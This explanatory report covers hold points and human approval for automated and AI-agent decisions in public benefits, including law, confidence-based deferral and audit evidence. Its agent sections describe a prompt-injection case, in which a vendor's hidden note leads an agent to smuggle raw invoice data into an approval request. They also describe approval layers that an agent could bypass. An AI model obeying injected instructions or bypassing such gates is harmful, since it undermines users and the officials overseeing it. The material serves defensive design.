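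The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

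By this reasoning, the modelling stage of a benefits pipeline could contain the legally important decision, even with an official at the end, if that official relies heavily on the score in practice. An agency that doesn't count how often its officials depart from the score can't tell whether Article 22 applies to it. As a precaution, the EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

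The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They were heading into negotiations on the final text, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

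The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI, a category that includes systems public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

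These requirements are useful, but they mostly ensure that someone *can* intervene. A system that carries on unless a person objects might comply, which would make the oversight a witness point. Article 14 requires a hold only when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera to a database. In that case, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" suggests that the second person should do more than approve the first person's answer.

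This two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are the fields where a false match is most likely to get someone detained. The rule also hasn't taken effect yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the remote identification and benefits systems described here, and the later one covers AI in products that have their own safety laws.

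Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, comes closer to requiring a hold. It sorts systems into four levels by how serious and reversible their effects are. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but at the upper two, a decision needs "specific human intervention points" along the way, and a person must make the final decision. A department could still repeat Michigan's mistake with averaged wages if it put all its intervention points at the end.

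Britain has instead loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. The Act generally allows significant automated decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

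The British safeguards are real, but for most decisions they work like an appeal, and most of the people MiDAS accused never appealed.

### Which of an AI agent's actions to hold

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can carry out tasks using tools, for instance to search files, run commands or send messages. A conventional benefits system makes one decision per claim, but an agent handling the same claim might take 40 actions, and its designers often can't predict which ones. An official who reviews only the final result may be too late to stop the agent from emailing the claimant's employer, but reviewing all 40 actions would take up nearly all of the official's time.

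Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 could pause and ask a person to approve an action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for deciding when to ask. The software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort the actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

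For an agent that handles benefit claims, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim file | Nothing to undo | Small | Allow |
| Save a draft letter | Yes | Small | Allow |
| Send a refusal letter | No | Serious | Ask a person |
| Stop a family's payments | Only after they have gone without | Serious | Ask a person |
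| Ask another agency for records | No | Depends on the records | Ask a person |
| Delete the original claim | No | Serious | Forbid |

The fifth action is included because it moves data into or out of the agency, which then has less control over what happens next. Expensive actions can need approval for a similar reason. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agent can read logs and look up documentation freely, but by default it has to ask before it submits a job. It still asks if the scientist has turned off confirmation for routine commands, so a scientist tired of routine prompts can't accidentally turn off this one too.

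Some designs use a check that falls between allowing an action outright and asking for approval first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that for medium-risk actions, the software should notify the user and leave a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. This is a witness point, since the action goes ahead if the user doesn't respond. The guide also suggests that software could learn what to approve automatically from what the user always approves. That seems fine for web searches, but for anything more serious, a careless reviewer would gradually train the software to stop asking.

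Many products already have a cruder version of this, an "always allow" button. Wang and colleagues found that remembering a choice this way was the most common method of reducing interruptions, and each click permanently expands what the agent may do. A safer method is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't affect anything important, and require approval only for actions outside it. Anthropic reports that this cut approval requests in its coding agent by 84%. This method depends on someone setting the sandbox's boundary correctly.

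Making more actions reversible also reduces the number that need a hold. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with coding agents, recommends checkpoints that let people undo an agent's changes, so they don't have to catch every problem beforehand. It also recommends that the agent confirm the goal and scope before it starts. Approving individual steps won't help much if the agent has misunderstood the task. Most of the developers found supervision demanding even when their overall workload fell, and the study advises managers to count supervision as work.

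### How the task stops and starts again

An approval step works roughly as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, consisting of a tool and the details it needs, such as "send letter", a claim number and a file.
2. Separate software intercepts the proposal before anything happens and compares it with the rules.
3. If the rules call for a person, the software saves the state of the task and shows the proposal to the reviewer.
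4. The reviewer approves it, changes the details or rejects it.
5. The software carries out the approved action and the agent continues. If the reviewer said no, the agent receives the refusal and can try another approach.

Actions have to be intercepted outside the agent because a language model can misread its instructions, and a document it reads may contain hidden text written to mislead it, an attack called prompt injection. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) therefore put a layer of software between the agent and all its tools. That layer can allow an action, block it, remove part of it or send it to a person. Like any hold, it fails if the agent can bypass it, for example through a second email tool that nobody connected to the layer.

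Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 50 times on each of three applications. A script approved every request automatically so that the runs could finish without anyone present. The runs therefore showed that a task can stop and resume, but not that a reviewer would notice a bad request.

A pause can last for days, and the facts may change in the meantime. Suppose the agent asks on Monday to send the mother's refusal letter. On Wednesday she sends in proof that she lost her second job, and on Thursday an official approves Monday's request. Before it acts, the software should check again for new information and confirm that the action is exactly the one the official saw. If the agent changes the attached file after approval, the action needs a new approval.

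### What the approver sees

Approval requests are often uninformative. Wang and colleagues found products that gave users little more than a choice of whether to allow an action, and many others that showed the raw command, which a programmer may understand but most other people won't. Better designs explain the risk or show exactly what would change in a file.

Even an accurate description of the next action can be misleading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send email and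 the filename looks ordinary, so the only problem is the raw data copied into the file several steps earlier.

The mother's refusal letter is the same kind of case. The question "Send decision letter to claimant?" looks routine and doesn't mention that the decision was based on last year's income.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 volunteers, assigned 20 to each version and asked everyone to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

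| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

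The last version stated, for instance, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. Reviewers had to judge whether this was a violation by comparing the statement with the original instruction, which appeared on the same screen. They could also open the log entries behind the statement.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, reviewers who saw the linked version approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The linked version also gave no advantage on violations that depended on a chain of steps, where each group approved 7 of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file was derived through a series of other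 files.

The even split between safe and unsafe requests makes the results hard to apply to ordinary work. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, and reviewers behave as they did with the linked version. They would stop seven or eight of the 10 and refuse about 140 legitimate requests. But people who see a bad request once a week would probably approve more of everything, including the bad ones.

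Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that traces where each file came from, this time letting it block actions on its own. They used two small language models as the agents and ran each 120 times on tasks containing an attack. Blocking reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks. The rates aren't directly comparable with those from the test with volunteers, but the result suggests that software should block clear violations before they reach a reviewer.

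The tracing software could also return "unknown" when its records were incomplete, and in these tests it blocked those actions too. As a result, when the researchers removed some of the records, the agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a plain statement of what evidence is missing. For example, an official who is told that nobody has confirmed the dates of the mother's income would know what to ask her.

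## Adding hold points to systems that cannot be opened

An agency often has to add a hold to a system that it can't inspect. It may have bought the software from a company that keeps the code secret, or it may own a model that its engineers can't follow. The agency can still add a hold in both cases, because it usually controls what goes into the system and what happens to the answers.

### Three kinds of closed system

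Some systems are closed because the owner keeps the code secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges were using to score people's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its owner didn't disclose how it calculated the scores. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the court allowed judges to use the scores as long as a score wasn't the sole basis for a sentence and came with five written warnings, one of them about the secrecy. Secret code may be simple, and a contract or a court order can open it to an independent expert. Until then, an agency using the program can add a hold before and after it, but needs the owner's help to add one between its internal steps.

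Other systems are too complex to understand, even for people who own every part of them. A large language model computes its answer from billions of numbers. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) doubt that a student using a chatbot for homework would gain anything from knowing what activates neuron 2,142. Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool that lets non-experts change a language model's internal state and watch the answer change. They tested it on 61 people and couldn't tell whether it taught them more than an existing teaching tool. The owner of such a model can still retrain it, record its confidence or make it produce intermediate judgements for an official to check.

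A supplier's service that the agency uses over the internet leaves the least room for hold points. The agency sends a claim and gets an answer, so it can add a hold only before sending the claim or after receiving the answer. The supplier may also change the model without telling anyone.

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) divides the problem differently, into secrecy, technical illiteracy and the scale of machine learning. Technical illiteracy means that the code is available but people can't read it. An agency in that position should probably start by hiring someone who can read it.

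### Working with outputs alone

A gateway is software that receives a system's results before anything can act on them, much like the layer that Luo and Leon-Garcia put between an AI agent and its tools. It compares each result with the agency's rules and either passes it to the payment system or stores it for an official. The gateway fails if it can be bypassed, for example if the supplier's software has its own login to the payment system.

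*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that help run computer networks and online services. It recommends gates that an agent can't bypass before any action that changes a system, with stricter checks as the agent gets more authority. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings. An agency could reasonably let a new system read files for some months before allowing its answers to trigger a payment or a letter.

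The gateway's triggers can use facts the agency already has, so they don't depend on the closed system. One trigger could hold every refusal. Another could hold any claim where the income record is more than six months old. This would stop the refusal of the claim from the mother whose tax record included a job she had lost, regardless of the model's confidence. The drawback is that someone has to think of each rule beforehand.

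Random sampling can find problems that nobody thought of. Suppose the service decides 10,000 claims a month, and the gateway holds 200 of them at random for officials to decide independently. If the service got six of the 200 wrong, its error rate is probably between about 1% and 6%, or 100 to 600 wrong decisions a month. But sampling protects only the families whose claims are held, and it can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among the 200.

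The agency can also run a second model on every claim and hold the claims where they disagree. How well this works depends mostly on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the main model gets 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and the second gets 1,000 wrong.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody looks | 50 | 400 |
| Only the main model wrong, so the hold can catch it | 450 | 100 |
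| Only the second model wrong, so the hold is unnecessary | 950 | 600 |
| Total held | 1,400 | 700 |

Two models trained on the same old files tend to make the same mistakes. A crude rule that uses different information, such as the date on a recent payslip, could be a better check than a sophisticated second model that also uses only last year's tax record.

Giving the closed system a smaller job can also help. Ehsan and Riedl point out that modern AI products often chain several parts together, and that people can inspect each part's inputs and outputs even when the part itself is closed. The agency could ask a language model only to extract the amounts and dates from the mother's documents, not to decide whether to pay her. An official could check those details when they conflict, and ordinary code could do the rest. This would give the agency a place for a hold point in the middle of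 the task without opening the model.

### Using the system's confidence

Many models calculate a probability for each possible answer, but a supplier may not pass these on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes log-probabilities, the same numbers on a logarithmic scale, as a step beyond ordinary access to outputs. A language model's probabilities are for the next piece of text, so the agency has to check how well they predict whether a decision is right.

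If the probabilities are reliable, the agency can use them to decide which claims deserve a review. The standard method is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and referrals in a 1970 paper. Suppose a review costs €20 of an official's time and a wrong decision costs €200, counting the harm to the family. If the model's answer has a 95% chance of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of 5% × €200, or €10, and a review isn't worth €20. If the chance is 85%, the expected cost is €30 and a review is worth it. In general, the software should refer a claim when:

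(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Here p is the probability that the model's answer is right. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

With these costs, the software refers anything below 90%.

Refusing a family that is entitled to money usually does more harm than paying one that isn't. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs €1,000 and a wrongful payment still costs €200, and let q be the probability that the family is entitled. The expected cost of refusing is q × €1,000, which is less than the €20 cost of a review only if q is under 2%. The expected cost of paying is (1 − q) × €200, which is less than €20 only if q is over 90%. An official should review every case where q is between 2% and 90%.

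If the model estimates a 5% chance that the mother is entitled, the version with equal costs refuses her claim automatically, because refusal has a 95% chance of being correct. The version with unequal costs sends her claim to an official, because refusing it has an expected cost of €50. If the estimated chance is 1%, both versions refuse her claim.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. The agency needs some past claims with known right answers that played no part in training the model. Say it has 999 of them and wants sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. It then takes these steps:

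1. For each past claim, it notes the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
2. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 900th, which is 90% of 999 + 1. Suppose this is 0.30.
3. For each new claim, the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.30.
4. If exactly one answer remains, the claim goes through. Otherwise, the software holds it.

A claim with probabilities of 80% for full payment, 15% for reduced payment and 5% for refusal proceeds automatically. If those probabilities are 55%, 35% and 10%, the claim has two plausible answers, so it waits for an official.

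The method is attractive because it mathematically guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer, however bad the model is. The guarantee requires new claims to come from the same mix as the old ones, and a recession or a new benefit rule can change that mix.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers all claims as a whole, but the agency mostly cares about the ones decided automatically. Suppose the guarantee allows 100 failures in 1,000 claims, and 600 claims get a single answer while 400 get two or three. If all 400 larger sets contain the right answer, all 100 failures can fall among the 600. One in six automatic decisions would then be wrong, even though the method met its guarantee.

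The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of people. If 100 of the 1,000 claimants recently lost a job, the sets could be right for only 54 of them and for 846 of the other 900, which still makes 90%. Agencies can calibrate separately for each group if they have enough files, but they have to know which groups to separate. And "right" means whatever the old files record. If officials wrongly refused similar mothers in the past and nobody corrected the files, those refusals will count as right.

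### Training a system to hand over cases

Chow's rule, as worked out above, treats the reviewer as always right. Learning to defer, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel described in 2018, drops this assumption. During training, the system can either answer a case or pass it to a person. If it answers, its penalty depends on whether the answer is right. If it passes the case on, it receives a penalty for using the reviewer, plus a penalty for any mistake the reviewer makes.

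Using the original costs of €20 and €200, the results could look like this:

| Kind of claim | Model right | Official right | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if an official decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal work | 80% | 75% | €40 | €70 |
| Income from abroad | 85% | 99% | €30 | €22 |

Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer would refer both kinds of claim, because the model is below 90% on each. A system that has learned to defer would refer only the claims with income from abroad. That choice seems arithmetically right, but an agency shouldn't be content to let software decide seasonal workers' claims when the software gets one in five wrong. The agency should find out why its officials make even more mistakes on these claims, since they may need training or permission to ask for payslips.

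The method needs past cases with both an official's decision and a reliable correct answer. An agency that automated its decisions years ago may have few of these. The system also learns how good the officials were at the time, so if the two people who understood foreign income retire, it will keep sending those claims to their replacements until someone retrains it.

If the agency has more control over the model, it can let officials correct the model's intermediate predictions. Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a model first predicts features that people have names for, then uses only those predictions to reach its answer. On knee X-rays, for example, it predicts features such as bone spurs and narrowed joints before it grades the arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can change that entry, and the model recalculates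 the grade.

A model for the child supplement might predict whether the family's income is steady and whether the tax record is up to date. An official who knew about the lost job could change both predictions to "no", which might turn the refusal into a payment. This is much better than only letting the official accept or reject the model's decision, because the official corrects the mistake itself and leaves a record of it.

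Someone has to choose these concepts and label many past claims with them, which is expensive. An official also can't correct a concept that the designers left out. If the model passes on its concepts as probabilities instead of yes or no, those probabilities can carry information unrelated to the named concept, so changing one may have odd effects.

### Errors made with confidence

A confidence trigger can miss most of a model's errors even when the confidence scores are accurate. Suppose a model is 97% sure of its answers on 9,000 claims and 80% sure on another 1,000, and is right at those rates. It makes 270 errors in the larger group and 200 in the smaller one. If the software holds only claims scored below 90%, officials can catch at most 200 of the 470 errors, and 270 families get wrong decisions that nobody reviews.

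Judged by average cost, letting these claims through without review makes sense, because each has an expected cost of only €6 and a review would cost €20. Someone who thinks a person should decide every refusal will reject that reasoning, and better confidence scores wouldn't change their mind.

Inflated confidence is worse. If the model is right only 85% of the time when it gives a probability of 97%, it makes 1,350 errors on the 9,000 claims and refers none of those claims to an official. The true expected cost is €30 a claim, so Chow's rule would have sent every claim to an official if it had used 85%. Sargeant and colleagues note that neural networks can be accurate overall and still give unreliable probabilities, and that developers rarely check these probabilities even for the whole population, let alone for separate groups.

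More sophisticated methods have the same problem. When a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the conformal set will often contain only that answer. Learning to defer helps only if the training files include similar mistakes labeled with the right answer. A concept bottleneck lets an official correct the model, but only after something has prompted them to open the file.

The agency can gauge how serious this is by counting how many errors in the gateway's random sample would also have been held by the confidence trigger. If the trigger would have held only 30% of them, the agency needs other triggers that don't depend on confidence, such as the gateway rules about refusals and old records.

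### Hiding an uncertain prediction or showing it with a warning

When a model is uncertain, the software can hide its prediction and leave the official to decide unaided. Sargeant and colleagues call this selective abstention. In what they call selective friction, the software instead shows the prediction with a warning, such as a yellow flag. Their article, which first appeared in August 2025, compares the two under UK law. It uses hypothetical examples from lending and criminal sentencing and reports no experiment, so it can't show which method leads to better decisions.

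They measure uncertainty with entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. A threshold of 0.47 catches predictions between about 10% and 90%. The range is always symmetrical around 50%, so an entropy trigger can't give more weight to wrongful refusals than to wrongful payments, as the 2% and 90% limits above do.

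Their main concern is that uncertain predictions aren't spread evenly across groups. A lender's model tends to be less certain about groups with short or patchy credit histories because it has less data to learn from. Suppose it is uncertain about 80 of 1,000 applicants from a well-documented group and 250 of 1,000 recent immigrants. If the model abstains in these cases, about three times as many immigrants wait for a manual decision, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get.

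A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing wrong decisions is a legitimate aim, but the lender would also have to show that abstention is reasonably necessary when it could instead recalibrate the model, set separate thresholds for different groups or use a warning. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is legally safer than abstention, because everyone goes through the same process and the official still has the model's information.

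Friction can also harm applicants. Suppose the model predicts, with low confidence, that an immigrant will repay a loan. The loan officer sees the yellow flag, treats it as a reason for suspicion and refuses. The applicant would have been better off if the software had approved the loan automatically. Sargeant and colleagues find this the most troubling case, and they cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. They describe that research as evidence about lenders, but it was about judges setting bail, so the findings may not apply to lending.

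Whether abstention is a disadvantage depends on how good the unaided decision is. A family facing an automatic refusal may be much better off with a slower decision by a person who can phone them. Hiding the prediction also stops it from influencing the official. The legal argument for friction therefore seems stronger than the practical one. A sensible compromise is for the official to record a view before seeing the prediction, as Durham's custody officers could have done with their risk tool.

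British data protection law's safeguards for automated decisions don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved, so a firm can perhaps avoid them by having a person review each uncertain prediction, marked with a yellow flag, even if that person agrees every time. Under equality law, whether the same arrangement is lawful depends on its results for different groups. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the model's uncertainty, whether the software intervened, and whether and why the person agreed.

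### Finding mismatches in advance

A yellow flag for uncertainty doesn't help when the model's confidence is high. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example based on loan officers' accounts. Ahmed is one of a bank's best customers, but its software rejects his loan application. The software's list of factors behind the decision looks normal to Nadia, the loan officer. She doesn't know that the software dates from a time when applicants could have only three active loans. The limit has since risen to five, and Ahmed has four.

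XAI stands for explainable AI, research on helping people understand why an AI system produced a result. Ehsan and colleagues brought seamful design into this field from its origins in ubiquitous computing. They use "seam" for a mismatch between what the designers assumed and what happens in real use, such as the old loan limit. Their process for finding these mismatches has three steps:

1. People who know the system imagine how it could break down, for example by refusing a good customer.
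2. They ask what they would do if they *wanted* to cause that breakdown. They go through six stages of the system's life, from data collection to later updates, and write each mismatch as an expectation and a reality.
3. They decide which mismatches to show the user. A mismatch earns its place only if it helps the user act on the system's output, argue against it or adapt it.

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power also use the method in the second step, because people find it easier to plan a failure than to guess where one might occur. An official trying to make the child supplement fail would fairly quickly think of using last year's tax record.

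Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, in sessions that lasted 65 minutes on average. The participants wrote down 85 mismatches and chose to reveal 47. Thirty-five of those 47 arose after the system had gone into use, which suggests that testing a model before release would miss many of them. All but one participant were new to seamful design, yet everyone found at least one mismatch. Participants were enthusiastic about the method, and several asked to see how many decisions each mismatch affected.

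This is weak evidence that the process improves decisions. Only five participants were loan officers, and the rest mostly built, studied or governed AI, although Ehsan and Riedl later described the participants as "real-world AI users". The researchers had favoured applicants who gave detailed examples of their work, so the group was probably keener than average. Nobody used the information to decide a real loan. Ehsan and colleagues call the findings "formative rather than evaluative".

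The process is still a good way to find triggers for a closed system, though its designers intended it mainly to inform users. Once someone has recorded that the loan limit changed, the bank can hold every rejection of an applicant with four or five active loans until it updates the model. It can also hold rejections based on last year's income. The bank doesn't need the code or the confidence score for either hold, and it doesn't have to rely on Nadia being alert.

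Ehsan and Riedl later proposed attaching notes to each recommendation showing who accepted or rejected similar ones, when and why. In their example, a salesman would have doubted an AI system's suggested price if he had known that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected its advice. These notes work even when the model is completely closed. Ehsan and Riedl also suggest breaking a question for a language model into smaller ones that a user can check more easily, to see whether the model is reliable on the subject. Lincroft and colleagues instead looked for seams inside the model. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for deliberate friction at important moments in an AI agent's work, partly because users get tired of approving things and stop reading. None of these works tested whether revealing a mismatch helps officials make better decisions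 on real cases.

### Pausing, resuming and keeping the evidence

When a gateway holds a result, it has to save everything needed to finish the job later. With a closed model, that includes the model's answer. If the software saves only the question and queries the model again after the official approves, the new answer may differ from the one the official saw. Each payment also needs a unique number that the payment system will accept only once. Otherwise, the software could pay twice if it crashes after making a payment but before recording it.

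Off-the-shelf products now handle much of this. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, the instructions for one of them, describes how the software can pause for a person's response before, for example, disconnecting a computer that may have been hacked. The software accepts only the first response, so two people can't give it conflicting orders, and it records who responded.

The timeout default depends on which version of the product a customer runs. In one version, if nobody responds, a request for approval fails after 24 hours and a longer form fails after 72 hours. In another, the form waits indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. A routine upgrade could therefore change what happens to unanswered cases. When a request fails, the hacked computer stays connected, so failure isn't necessarily a safe outcome.

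Elastic can also send approval links through the messaging service Slack that people can use without signing in. Anyone who gets hold of a link could release the held action, which defeats the purpose of naming an authorised person. Elastic warns customers not to use these links for destructive or hard-to-reverse actions, but the feature is on by default.

After the release, the agency needs a record that lets someone else reconstruct the decision. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) defines an evidence bundle as a collection of documents that people can add to but not alter, with a digital fingerprint that exposes any tampering. It uses bundles for approving whole AI systems, but they would suit single decisions too. The bundle for the mother's claim would contain:

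- the claim exactly as the agency sent it to the model, with the date of each income figure
- the model's version and settings, and the answer and confidence score it returned
- the version of the rule that held the claim
- what the official saw, decided and gave as a reason

How the agency organises these files matters a great deal. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from AI agents that develop financial strategies. A language model acted as the auditor and had the same number of lookups in each version.

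| What the auditor received | Requested evidence it found | Decisions that could be replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files arranged by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without that arrangement | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Only the final files | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

A patient human auditor might do better with the disorganised files, but an agency with thousands of appeals can't count on every auditor being patient. The replay also used a saved proposal from the system's "Judge" component instead of generating a new one. An auditor can do the same with a closed model, keeping its answer fixed and rerunning all the ordinary software around it.

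*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes re-execution, which runs the saved inputs through today's system, from historical replay, which reconstructs the decision under the rules that applied at the time. If the income limit rose in June and the mother appeals a decision from April, re-execution might show that she would now get the money, but only historical replay can show whether the April decision was right.

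Software can also check that a bundle is complete before letting an official release a case. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) describes several systems that run such checks, including one with 43 criteria drawn from the EU's AI Act, and then discusses when evidence about an old version can count for a new one. An agency faces that question whenever its supplier updates the model. The safest policy is to treat earlier test results as expired until someone shows that the update couldn't have affected them. Completeness checks don't measure the quality of the evidence, however, so a bundle with last year's tax record in the right folder would pass.

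### What to put in the contract

An agency can keep good records of how it used a supplier's model and still be unable to explain what the model did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the instructions it gave the assistant and the documents the assistant consulted, but only the model's provider can check whether someone corrupted the training data. A regulator who sees nothing but the assistant's outputs can draw only tentative conclusions.

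They also point out that silent updates make old results impossible to reproduce, and that there is no standard way to get evidence from a provider or to prove which version of a model was running. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to the most advanced AI systems is at the developer's discretion. The agency therefore has to ask for what it needs before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

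| Contract term | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| The supplier identifies the model version with each answer, gives notice of changes and keeps old versions running until appeals have ended | To test updates before they affect anyone and to replay old decisions |
| Each answer comes with a confidence score | To use Chow's rule or conformal prediction |
| Results go only to the agency's gateway | To make sure that a hold blocks every route |
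| The supplier hands over listed logs within a fixed number of days | To investigate complaints before the evidence disappears |
| The agency may run its own tests and see error rates for separate groups | To find out whether the system treats some people worse |
| An independent expert may inspect secret code and report any faults to the agency | To check a system that the agency can't read |

The contract should list each item, because the common labels are ambiguous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box access" to mean access to logs and instructions but not the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* uses the same term for limited access to those internals, including log-probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box". A supplier that promised grey-box access could therefore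 provide logs without confidence scores, or the reverse, and claim to have met the contract.

British public bodies also have a legal duty to ask some of these questions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken equality law by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that the duty applies when a public body buys a system, and that a buyer who never asks whether the confidence scores are reliable for each group is unlikely to meet it.

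A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. That model might be less capable and would need staff to maintain it, but the agency would have access to the model's confidence scores and would decide when to change versions.

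## What people do when a case is held for them

A well-built hold puts the mother's claim on an official's screen, with the dates of both income figures next to it. Whether she gets her money then depends on what the official does, and decades of research suggest that people are poor at checking the output of machines.

### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments should stop relying on human oversight of algorithms. He studied 41 policy documents that call for it, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven say that human input must be "meaningful". He concludes that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

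People tend to accept wrong advice from software, and when they override the software, they often do so in the wrong cases. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust it more even when the answer is wrong. Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Checking the algorithm may also be harder than the job it replaced, because an agency usually adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

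Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* relied on judges' discretion, then upheld the sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the risk score. But a risk score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

The reviewer also tends to get the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the detectives less responsible than the chief and the suppliers, which seems fair because they chose to use the system.

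He would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would have to publish its reasons and show that reviewers can do their job. It would test this in experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Software could mostly decide alone if it was trustworthy and the decision needed little discretion. People would decide alone if the software was untrustworthy and the decision needed a lot. In between, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

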